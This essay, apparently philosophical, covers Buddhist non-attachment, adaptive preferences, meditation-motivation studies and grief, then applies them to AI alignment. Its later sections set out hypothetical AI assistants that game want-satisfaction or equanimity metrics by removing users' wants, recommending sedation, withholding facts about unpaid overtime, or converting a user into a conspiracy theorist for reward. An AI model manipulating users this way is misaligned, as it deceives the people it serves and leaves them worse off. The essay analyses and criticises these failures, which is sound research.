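One obstacle is the Buddha's comparison of people who pursue sensual pleasure to a leper burning his sores. He says they mistake something painful for something pleasant, which seems to imply that the walk by the lake is really suffering. Baker takes him to mean that craving keeps pleasure from being fully satisfying, and that chasing pleasure won't bring lasting happiness. The Buddha says in the same discourse that such people find "a certain measure of satisfaction and enjoyment", which supports this interpretation.

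Baker's argument shows that Buddhists don't have to be pessimists, but not that most lives are good. He is willing to grant that, from a Buddhist perspective, the total welfare of all human beings so far has been negative. A tranquilist also can't use the argument. Baker can say that the light on the water adds something good to the walker's life, but on Gloor's theory it can only keep cravings away. So the theory implies that if she feels even a faint wish for brighter colours, she would have been better off in dreamless sleep.

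Baker has argued elsewhere that well-being in Buddhism, so far as it depends on a person's mind, is a matter of "higher-order equanimity", presumably an even attitude towards one's own feelings. This would be a separate account of a good life, because it concerns neither how much pleasure people feel nor how many of their wants they satisfy. It also avoids the problem of the empty world, since someone who is unconscious or was never born has no attitude to anything.

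But if equanimity were all that mattered, the villain who blocked someone's capacity for pleasure would not harm her as long as she took it calmly. Counting enjoyment as good too would avoid this result. Ruth would then have to decide how much enjoyment to give up for more equanimity, and she couldn't settle that by counting the cravings she has left.

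## Does giving up wants amount to resignation?

Ruth's training rid her of every want she had failed to satisfy. A critic could say that she had talked herself out of wanting things she couldn't get, rather than become wise. But she also stopped wanting some things she already had, which weakens that objection.

The fox in La Fontaine's fable rejects the grapes only because he can't reach them. He is nearly starving and the grapes are ripe, but they hang on a high trellis, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

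*Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, uses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes to argue against the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster uses the term "adaptive preference" for a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit what someone can get.

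### Contented people with bad lives

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Sen (1985) imagines someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom social conditioning has made satisfied with his lot. Sen thinks it absurd to say this man is doing well just because he is happy. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but denies that it is the only thing that matters. Religion is the first source of conditioning he mentions, so Buddhists can't assume the objection applies only to other people.

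In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a real woman in India who worked at a brick kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children. She didn't protest or waste energy getting upset, because she thought this was how things were and would be. Out of context, this could pass for a description of a sage, since the Buddha's trained disciple doesn't rebel against loss either.

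Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it, and didn't think of themselves as malnourished, until a government programme taught them about health. Afterwards they were much more discontented and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Yet they were pleased with the changes and wouldn't have gone back to their old way of life, even though someone who judged their lives by counting frustrated wants might conclude that the programme had harmed them.

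Some critics reply that people in these situations never preferred them. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along but decided that asking for it was pointless, in which case the remedy is to pay her properly. Nussbaum thinks it went further, because Jayamma seemed to lack even the sense that anyone was wronging her.

### Changing a want on purpose

Elster objects to only some of the wants that change to fit the world. The fox's want changes without his choosing or noticing it. Someone who plans her own character, by contrast, sees that a want is making her miserable, decides she would be better off without it and works to lose it. Elster counts Stoic and Buddhist practice as this kind of deliberate planning.

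In one of the chapter's epigraphs, S.-C. Kolm writes that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. A Buddhist fox might admit that the grapes were probably delicious and that he couldn't reach them, but recognize that eating them would have satisfied him only briefly.

Buddhists do sometimes come close to calling the grapes sour, though. In one exercise, meditators look for something repulsive in what attracts them. A meditator who tried this only on things she couldn't have would be deliberately talking herself out of wanting them, which the fox does without meaning to.

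*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that the character planner, unlike the fox, ends up with preferences that fit together. For instance, the fox may still think that ripe grapes are the best food, and would happily eat an identical bunch on a lower branch. Someone who had really lost interest in grapes wouldn't care which branch they were on.

These ideas suggest four tests for someone who has stopped wanting something:

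1. Did she choose to change?
2. Did she know what she was giving up, and does she know why she stopped wanting it?
3. Could she change back without losing her home, her income or her friends?
4. If somebody offered her the better option, would she take it?

The fourth test is easy to misread, because the fox would probably eat the grapes too if he could reach them. But he would first have to stop saying they were sour. Sen points out that there is nothing puzzling about a person who still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. Unlike the fox, she can admit that the thing is good before anyone offers it.

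### A king, a packer and a violinist

Bhaddiya, the king who became a monk, does well on the first three tests. He chose to leave his palace, he knew what living in one was like, and monks in his tradition can return to lay life. On the fourth test, he would presumably refuse the palace if someone offered it back, but that counts against him only if a palace is better than a forest, which is the question here. This test works badly for luxuries, though it works well for clean water, which almost everyone agrees is better than dirty water.

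Nussbaum addresses this by arguing that governments should make sure people can have certain important things, not that they use them. Bhaddiya could have had a comfortable life and declined it, whereas the women in Andhra Pradesh had no access to clean water. A boy whose parents sent him to a monastery at seven is harder to assess, because he didn't choose the life, has never tried another, and might disgrace his family by leaving. He may have as much equanimity as Bhaddiya, but his contentment is weaker evidence that the life is good for him.

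Suppose Lena packs parcels in a warehouse that makes her work unpaid overtime. The company offers a free mindfulness course. She takes it and stops lying awake composing speeches to her supervisor. She chose the course, but if nobody has told her the overtime is illegal, her calm is not well informed. The most useful question is whether she would still sign a petition or apply for a better job. If she would, the course has eased her distress without making her resigned. If she now thinks that wanting fair pay is a sort of craving, the course has made her easier to exploit.

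Employers may have mixed motives for offering such courses. In *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Motivation*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for managers, a meditation instructor at a large American corporation says chief executives like mindfulness because it makes stress the employee's responsibility rather than the boss's. The courses could also backfire on the company, since some researchers suspect that mindful people notice more clearly when a workplace conflicts with their values and lose the motivation to work there. Even if Lena passed all four tests, her employer would still owe her the money, because the tests are about her state of mind and not about whether she was treated fairly.

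Joan, a violinist, has arthritis and can no longer play in an orchestra. She was miserable for a year. Then she began to teach, without deciding to, and noticed that she hadn't thought about the orchestra for weeks. She fails the first test, since her want faded without her awareness, but it would be harsh to compare her with the fox. She doesn't pretend that orchestras are dull, and if a new drug restored her hands, she would return to the orchestra at once.

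Her case suggests that the first test is too strict. Most people's wants change without a plan, and few adults who once longed to be astronauts lost that wish by deceiving themselves. It may be enough that Joan approves of the change when she sees how it happened. But approval doesn't settle the question either, because Jayamma might have approved of her own patience. The second and fourth tests matter more. It would be worrying if Joan stopped asking her doctor about new treatments.

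Philosophers also disagree about how far to trust people who say they are content with an illness or disability. People in that position know what it is like, which healthy people don't, but they also have a strong motive to adapt. Dismissing whatever they say as sour grapes would be insulting. Asking Joan what she would do if offered a cure at least takes her answer seriously.

### Does meditation make people less motivated?

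Meditation might lead even a well-informed person to do nothing. Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018), in *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, tested whether a single short session makes people less keen to do things. In their first experiment, 109 online workers listened to one of two 15-minute recordings. One repeatedly brought their attention back to their breath, and the other told them to think about whatever came to mind. They then learned they would have to solve ten difficult anagrams. The meditators were 0.46 standard deviations less motivated, on a score that combined how keen they felt with how long they were willing to spend.

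The pattern held in later experiments with different tasks. In France, 148 employed people edited a student's cover letters, and the meditators were less motivated whether the researchers described the work as pleasant or unpleasant. In another experiment, participants copied out a software company's legal small print for a chance to win $10. The meditators were again less motivated, but they typed about as many words as the others.

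Hafenbrack and Vohs then pooled their results, including experiments they hadn't published.

| | Experiments | People | Effect of mindfulness (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 6 | 745 | −0.28 | −0.43 to −0.13 |
| Performance | 14 | 1,588 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 |

Meditation reduces motivation slightly. In a randomly chosen pair of one meditator and one non-meditator, the meditator would be less motivated about 58% of the time.

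Surprisingly, people who cared less about a task did it equally well. The researchers propose that two effects of meditation cancel out. It makes people think less about the future and feel less energised, which lowers their motivation, but it also frees them from their worries, which helps them concentrate. The researchers have some evidence for each effect. But they asked about energy and thoughts of the future only after people had finished the task, and they did not measure motivation in the experiment on worries, so no single experiment shows the two effects cancelling out.

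INSEAD Knowledge tells managers that mindfulness "seems to discourage them from working hard", but this goes beyond the data, since the meditators' work was no worse. For a Buddhist, the results are quite encouraging, as are those for the meditators who played for money and did as well as other people, with less sign of excitement in their brains. But a dull task for a stranger, such as copying small print, is a poor test of resignation, because people can fail to look forward to it without having given up on life.

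No direct replication seems to have appeared, but several studies have examined goals that people care about. Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022), in *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, asked people to name something they wanted to achieve within a week. Participants then meditated for ten minutes or watched a video about the history of emojis. The meditators became more motivated by interest in the goal or by its value to them, with an advantage of 0.48 standard deviations over the video group. Meditation made no clear difference to how much rewards and pressure motivated people, or to whether they lacked motivation altogether.

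The two studies are compatible, though their findings look opposed. Meditation may reduce people's motivation for tasks that others set them, while leaving motivation for their own goals unchanged or raising it. Carleton University's *Mindfully Motivated* describes a supporting study by Aidan Smyth and Marina Milyavskaya, in which ten minutes of meditation seemed to sustain or raise motivation for personal goals, but not for a laboratory task. This resembles the difference Payutto would see between Sarah, who wants a clean floor, and Harry, who is sweeping to get sweets.

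The evidence is still thin. Of the 147 people whom Oberleiter and colleagues randomly assigned, 56 dropped out or didn't finish the recording or video, so the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. With only 91 people left, the study could also easily have missed a modest loss of motivation. *A multicenter feasibility study on implementing a brief mindful breathing exercise* found that university students were more motivated for a class that began with such an exercise, but the students rated their own motivation and knew they had done the exercise. Li, Meng and colleagues (2023) searched five databases for *A meta-analysis of the association between mindfulness and motivation* and found only seven intervention studies that met their criteria.

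All these experiments cover only the minutes after a short exercise, so they can't show whether years of practice weaken people's ambitions. The drop in self-directedness at the Spanish monastery is a better reason to ask that question.

### Love and grief

Wants that involve other people are harder to judge than wants for jobs or grapes. If Nadia's daughter died and Nadia was hardly disturbed, most people would wonder whether she had loved her.

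Nussbaum thinks the worry about resignation is reasonable. In Queen Mary University of London's *An interview with Martha Nussbaum on Neo-Stoicism* (2012), she accepts the Stoic theory that emotions contain judgements about what matters, but rejects the Stoics' advice about which judgements to make. *Martha Nussbaum, Upheavals of Thought*, a review of her book, explains that she ties emotions to a person's sense of her own flourishing. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Upheavals of Thought*, she says she doesn't fear every catastrophe in the world, only damage to her "own cherished relationships and projects". On this account, to grieve is to recognise that somebody important to one's own life has gone, so a mother who lost her child and felt no grief would be failing to recognise something true.

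Her best example is Cicero. A good Stoic father was supposed to say, when his child died, "I was always aware that I had begotten a mortal." Cicero had been writing the usual Stoic consolations to a bereaved friend shortly before his own daughter died, and her death devastated him. When his friend Atticus told him that so much grief was unseemly, Cicero answered that he couldn't go about his normal business and didn't think he ought to.

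Nussbaum still finds Stoic therapy useful for people who care too much about money and status. She would probably agree with Payutto that Nadia should stop worrying about what her friends think of the bakery. But Nussbaum objects to extending the therapy to the people we love. When the interviewer asks whether compassion could be a more Buddhist sort of concern, without attachment or aversion, she says it could, but it wouldn't really be an emotion, because it would involve no deep attachment and no upheaval.

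It isn't obvious that Buddhists want to remove special feeling for others. Wong (2006), in *Attachment and Detachment in Daoism, Buddhism, and Stoicism*, notes that both Buddhism and Stoicism seem to recommend this, but that the kind of detachment they mean is unclear. Lawrence Becker thinks even the Stoics wanted people to become resilient, not to stop feeling anything special for their families.

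*Equanimity and Intimacy* (McRae, 2013) goes further and argues that equanimity is central to loving relationships. McRae draws on two Tibetan teachers, Patrul Rinpoche and Khenpo Ngawang Pelzang, and on feminist philosophers who think people overcome their biases by talking with others. She argues that such conversations depend on equanimity. Nadia's attachment, for example, makes her love her daughter less well. While she is dreading her friends' reaction, she can't listen properly to what her daughter says about medicine. Once the dread subsides, she hears that her daughter has been unhappy for two years.

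This is a good answer to the charge that equanimity makes people cold, at least while the people they love are alive, but it doesn't settle how an equanimous person should grieve. The two sides are closer than they appear, because a Buddhist can allow sorrow as a first arrow and object only to what people add to it, such as the demand that the death should never have happened. Sorrow alone can express the judgement that the loss matters. If Nadia wept for her daughter and would have given anything to have her back, nobody could accuse her of valuing her daughter less because she had lost her.

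A disagreement remains about how quickly a person should recover from a loss. If equanimity shows in how soon someone returns to her usual state, a widower who is cheerful within days of his wife's death has a great deal of it, and his friends would probably find that disturbing. Cicero thought he ought not to carry on as normal after his daughter died, which suggests that he owed it to her to stay upset for a while. A Buddhist could reply that some people recover quickly from a death without having loved any less. That seems true, but then speed of recovery is a poor measure of how wise someone is about love.

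Defenders of strict non-attachment cannot give this reply. They hold that parents should give up the thought "my child", and on Nussbaum's account grief depends on that thought.

### Why practitioners hold back

People who already like the idea of non-attachment have some of the same worries. Tremblay and Van Gordon (2023) interviewed six women and four men from British yoga centres for *Exploring Awareness and Resistance to Nonattachment in Relation to Mental Health*. The participants mostly thought non-attachment was good but disagreed about what it was. One contrasted it with being controlling, another with expecting something in return for a favour, and a third with judging one's experiences.

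Several participants had seen non-attachment go wrong. One woman said she had come to think "I don't care anymore" about situations that used to drain her, and wondered whether she had taken it too far. Another participant had known people who thought they were spiritual and non-attached when they were just detached. This use of spiritual ideas to avoid one's feelings is called "spiritual bypassing".

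They also disagreed about how much to leave to fate. One was sure that things turn out better when she stops resisting and lets life guide her. Another thought that people who drift along, trusting life to provide, miss opportunities they would have noticed if they had been looking. She tried to keep a direction without insisting on a particular result, which is close to how Kate might train for a race. The first woman's approach is riskier. It would be fine for Joan's arthritis but bad advice for Lena, who won't be paid for her overtime unless she pursues it.

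One participant often imagined losing someone she couldn't picture her life without, so that she would cope better when it happened. The Stoic father who remembers that his child is mortal does much the same. Tremblay and Van Gordon compare this habit to being constantly on guard against threats, and suggest that it makes non-attachment seem like something people need only in bad times. That could put people off, though the interviews can't show how often it does.

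The older participants were more comfortable with letting go completely. The researchers suggest this comfort may come with psychological maturity. But older people have fewer options left, so some of it could be an adaptive preference. The researchers did not ask them what they would do if those options came back.

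## Could a system built to promote human flourishing aim at equanimity?

Wants that shrink to fit what people can get are also a practical problem for designers of AI systems, because these systems learn from people's wants and can change them. Researchers call the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values "alignment". One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the AI system to give answers that the program rates highly.

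Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are a poor target for a system that helps someone with many parts of her life over a long time. A preference ranks one option above another without recording the reason. Ruth might have wanted her promotion because she liked the work, or because she couldn't bear to see a colleague get it, and her choices could look the same either way. A Buddhist might call the first motive chanda and the second craving.

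Preferences also change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and Nussbaum on people whose wants adapt to their circumstances. A system could try to satisfy the wants people would have if they were better informed. That works when someone is wrong about a fact, but not when addiction, oppression or a new way of life has changed what she cares about, because her new wants may be no better informed than her old ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that any method of sorting good preferences from bad ones has to rely on value judgements from outside the method.

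Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and let the people it affects negotiate those standards. They point out that people who rate AI answers already do something like this when they judge whether an answer follows the instructions or is harmless, rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

### What "positive alignment" takes from Buddhism

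In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should actively support human flourishing. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They compare current alignment research, which mostly tries to prevent harm, to psychology when it mostly studied illness. They also argue that people often prefer things that don't improve their well-being, since they may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

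The researchers give Buddhism one sentence in their survey of what flourishing might be, describing it as treating flourishing as "liberation from craving and misperception" rather than the accumulation of good experiences. They cover Aristotle, Confucius and the existentialists in a similar way and don't choose between these views. They think a system should be able to represent several ideas of a good life and help people reason about the trade-offs.

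They mention one possible drawback of the Buddhist ideal: non-attachment to material things "may stymie economic progress and innovation" if enough people adopt it. They offer no evidence for this. Sales of new phones would presumably fall if millions of people stopped craving them, but inventors can work hard because they enjoy solving problems. In the short experiments on motivation, the meditators also did their tasks as well as everyone else. Slower growth would matter much more in a poor country than in a rich one. The warning is a reasonable guess about one effect of non-attachment, but it doesn't show that people would be worse off overall.

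Some companies might have financial reasons to resist this ideal. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that commercial pressure will push AI systems towards whatever users reward in the moment. A company that earns money from advertising has little to gain from an assistant that helps people want less, but an employer like Lena's might buy one that made her stop wanting her overtime pay.

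Laukkonen and colleagues worry mainly about paternalism. A system that promotes flourishing may have to resist a user's immediate requests for the sake of her long-term good, and somebody has to decide what that good is. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which the user authorises the system to help her act on her own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which other people define or enforce those goals. They think any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

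### Removing wants can be cheaper than meeting them

A system that aimed to satisfy people's wants could promote something like non-attachment by accident. Before her training, Ruth had ten wants, seven of them met. Suppose an AI system has 3 units of effort to use on her behalf. Meeting a want takes 3 units, because promotions and houses are hard to get. Removing a want takes 1, because the system only has to talk to her. The system could meet one want, so that eight out of ten were met, or 80%. Or it could remove all three unmet wants, so that seven out of seven were met, or 100%. If the designers told it to maximise the share of wants met, it would remove the three unmet wants.

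Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system could also give Ruth new wants that the world already satisfies, such as wanting a distant red tree to be red, for 1 unit each.

| Measure | Now | Meet one want | Remove three unmet wants | Add three wants already met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants met | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Share of wants met | 70% | 80% | 100% | 77% |
| Wants met minus frustrated wants | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
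| Frustrated wants | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Getting Ruth the promotion isn't the system's best choice on any of these measures. If the designers reward it for each want she satisfies, it gives her many trivial wants, and if they penalize it for each frustrated want, it removes the ones that are hard to satisfy.

The result depends on how much effort each option takes. If removing a want took as much effort as meeting one, the system could remove only one. Ruth would then have seven out of nine wants met, or 78%, and meeting a want would be slightly better. If removing a want took half as much effort, the system could remove two, and she would have seven out of eight, or 88%. So on this measure, removal is better if it takes at most half the effort of meeting a want. For an AI system that is good at conversation and has no control over promotions, it will often take much less than half.

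A system that planned further ahead might not stop at 100%. Ruth's friends could move away and her children could become unhappy, so wanting close friends and happy children puts her future score at risk. The system would have a reason to weaken those wants as well.

None of this shows that losing a want is bad. Ruth's own training removed the same three wants, and she may be better off without them. But the score would be the same whether she had lost a desire for clean water, a promotion or membership of an exclusive club. An optimiser that removed the desire for clean water in Andhra Pradesh would score higher than the government programme that taught the women there to demand it, and it would cost less because it would not need to install pipes.

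### How to fake a calm user

Designers might try to avoid this by measuring equanimity directly with a questionnaire. But a questionnaire that works tolerably well when nobody is trying to raise the score may stop working when a powerful system is. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Sedation is the crudest way to raise an equanimity score. If a care home judged its management software by how calm the residents were, recommending higher doses of sedatives would improve the software's rating. A heavily sedated man could truthfully agree with "Whatever happens I remain serene", and he would probably not get excited by presents either. Equanimity scales are already poor at distinguishing calm from apathy among ordinary volunteers, and they would be much worse at it if software were producing the apathy.

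Persuasion is harder to notice. Suppose a company judges its assistant by users' weekly equanimity scores, and Lena asks whether her unpaid overtime is legal. The honest answer would upset her, at least for this week. The assistant could instead change the subject to her breathing, tell her that resentment is a form of clinging, or remark, just before she fills in the questionnaire, on how much calmer she has become. Each of these might raise her score without making her wiser.

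*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than nagging them about vegetables. So it soothes her, and she goes on eating badly but ends up truly satisfied.

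### Systems that can change their own judge

The mathematics behind Alice's case is fairly simple. Let *a*ₜ be what the system does at step *t*, and let *θ*ₜ be the person's state of mind at that step, including her wants and beliefs. If she judges each action by her state of mind at the time, the system's total reward is

*R*(*θ*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*θ*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*θ*₂, *a*₂) + …

Each of the system's actions can change the person's state of mind, so the system can earn more points by making the person easier to please. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then earns 100 points for each one it shows him. The loss and the gain cancel out after two steps, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

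Researchers first noticed this problem in recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that such systems gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a similar problem with a general assistant, which might persuade people to give it easier instructions. They suggest building systems that do their best within each task but have no preference about which task they get.

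Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Three of the eight show why equanimity is an especially awkward goal.

Judging a system's influence by a person's original wants seems to protect her from manipulation, but it also holds her to those wants. Ruth wanted the promotion before her training, so a system that used her original standards might never help her let go of it, even if she later saw that it was making her miserable. If the system used her final wants instead, she would approve of any influence that succeeded in changing them, including manipulation.

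Carroll and colleagues also propose a strict rule that a system may act only if the action is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Both the ambitious Ruth and the calm Ruth would have to accept the training, so if the ambitious Ruth would hate to lose her ambition, the system must leave her alone. This rule is very safe, but it would also rule out a lot of good teaching, since many people become glad of a change they would once have refused.

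Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose five limits on how they do it. One is "reflective endorsement", the requirement that a person looking back at the end should approve of what happened. This gives little protection against a system that produces calm, because someone who has become content with everything will also be content with how she got there. Another is "inner coherence", which limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values. A system could also meet that limit by removing wants, because someone who wants very little has few wants that can conflict with each other or with her goals and values.

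The other three would do more to protect Lena and Alice. A system must not add to a person's factual errors about things that affect her wants, so it couldn't tell Lena that her overtime was legal. When it is unsure what she really wants, it should keep her options open, so it shouldn't encourage her to resign or sign away her claim. It must also stay within a set limit on how far and how fast her wants move from where they would otherwise have gone.

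That budget depends on what "otherwise" means. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, so a meditation assistant could be compared with a human meditation teacher. This is sensible because years of Buddhist training are supposed to change a person's wants enormously, and a budget based on no teaching at all would forbid that change. But Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the budget should be or how anyone would measure a person's wants accurately enough to enforce it.

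### What developers measure and promise now

Current measures of flourishing mostly leave out equanimity. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions had correct answers. For the others, language models acting as experts judged the replies. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 against a target of 90, though newer models have since replaced it.

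In this benchmark, happiness means how satisfied people are with their lives and how happy or unhappy they usually feel. None of the seven definitions mentions calm, equanimity or non-attachment. The definition of character includes giving up some happiness now for more later, but someone can do that while intensely craving the later happiness. A few questions concern emotional resilience. The faith section includes a quiz on world religions, so a model may earn marks for knowing what Buddhists believe. The benchmark rates a model's answers, not their effect on people. Laukkonen and colleagues want studies that follow users over time to see whether they grow or become dependent.

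In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a framework for measuring AI's effects on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Equanimity isn't a separate dimension, but it could belong under emotional or spiritual well-being. The researchers stress that the framework is not a ready-made reward for training AI systems.

AI companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI now tells its models in its Model Spec to love humanity, be curious and be warm, and the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 describes qualities such as honesty, care and open-mindedness. Laukkonen and colleagues do not mention calm or non-attachment among the qualities they cite from either document. The qualities they do cite are traits of the model,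 and they think the companies still need to specify which parts of users' well-being a model should support.

*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, draws much more on Buddhism. It proposes building mindfulness, flexibility about goals, a weaker boundary between self and others, and boundless care into AI systems. But these are dispositions of the model, meant to make it safer, and a model could have all of them without making its users any happier.

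### Three ways to include equanimity

Suppose Lena tells her assistant that she can't sleep because she keeps thinking about her unpaid overtime. How the assistant should reply depends on the role its designers gave equanimity among its goals.

If equanimity is the only objective, the assistant should do whatever calms her most. It may teach her a useful breathing exercise, but it has no reason to mention that the company owes her money, and some reason not to. This design is also hard to reconcile with Buddhism, because maximising calm alone leaves out the compassion and understanding that separate equanimity from indifference. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against any single stand-in for well-being, partly because a good life may include struggle and even suffering.

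If equanimity is one dimension among several, Lena's finances count too, so the assistant has a reason to tell her about the money. The method of combining the scores then becomes important. Hilliard and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root, so that a very low score in one part of life pulls down the total. But it still allows some bad trades. Suppose a user scored 70 on each of seven dimensions, one of which was equanimity. If a system raised her equanimity to 100 by making her indifferent to her friends, and her relationships fell to 50, the total would go up slightly:

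(100 × 50 × 70⁵)^(1/7) ≈ 70.2

Ruan and colleagues suggest safeguards to stop a gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another. A rule that no dimension may fall by more than, say, 5 points would block this trade.

Even that rule assumes that the dimensions are separate. Hilliard and colleagues' definition of good relationships includes having ones that are "as satisfying as one would want them to be". A lonely man could meet that standard by making friends or by no longer wanting any. Their definition of financial stability mentions worry about paying the bills, and Lena could stop worrying without being able to pay them. A system that lowered people's wants could therefore raise several scores at once and make their whole lives appear to have improved. Ruan and colleagues would combine what people report with evidence about their behaviour and circumstances. This would help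 because a rent payment, for example, is much harder to fake than peace of mind.

The remaining possibility is to help with equanimity only when someone asks. This fits Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of consented guidance. They also imagine a market in which people choose add-ons that give a general AI system particular values. A Buddhist could choose one that helped her notice craving, and her neighbour could choose one that helped him win races. Both could get help without anyone first deciding whether the Buddha was right about happiness.

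Consent has to come from the person whose wants will change. If Lena's employer buys a calming assistant for the warehouse, Lena hasn't consented. Laukkonen and colleagues' example of an add-on is a package that a parent buys for home-schooling. Buying one to make a child less attached to things would raise the same doubts as sending a boy to a monastery at seven.

Lena's request shows that consent isn't enough, either. She asked for help sleeping, not legal advice, so an assistant that did exactly what she asked could leave her calm but cheated. The standards of a role can fill this gap, because neither a good adviser nor a good meditation teacher would treat her calm as proof of success. The adviser would teach her the breathing exercise and also tell her that she could claim the money. The teacher would ask whether she still enjoyed things, watch for signs that she felt cut off from herself,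 and suggest that she stop if the practice was harming her.

The most defensible way for developers to include equanimity would be to have the system offer help with it on request, and to judge the system by how it gives that help. They could check whether it told the truth, explained what a user might lose as well as gain, and respected her decision to stop. They shouldn't reward it for her equanimity score, because that would bring back the incentive to fake one. They could still use the score for research, but preferably someone other than the assistant would ask the questions.

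People sometimes change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe another version of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her a burger. There may be no clear answer about which request it should obey. The case for obeying the later one is stronger when a person has asked for help giving up a desire, because otherwise she could lose the freedom to take it up again. If Ruth trained herself not to care about promotions and then decided to apply for the next one, her assistant should help her apply.
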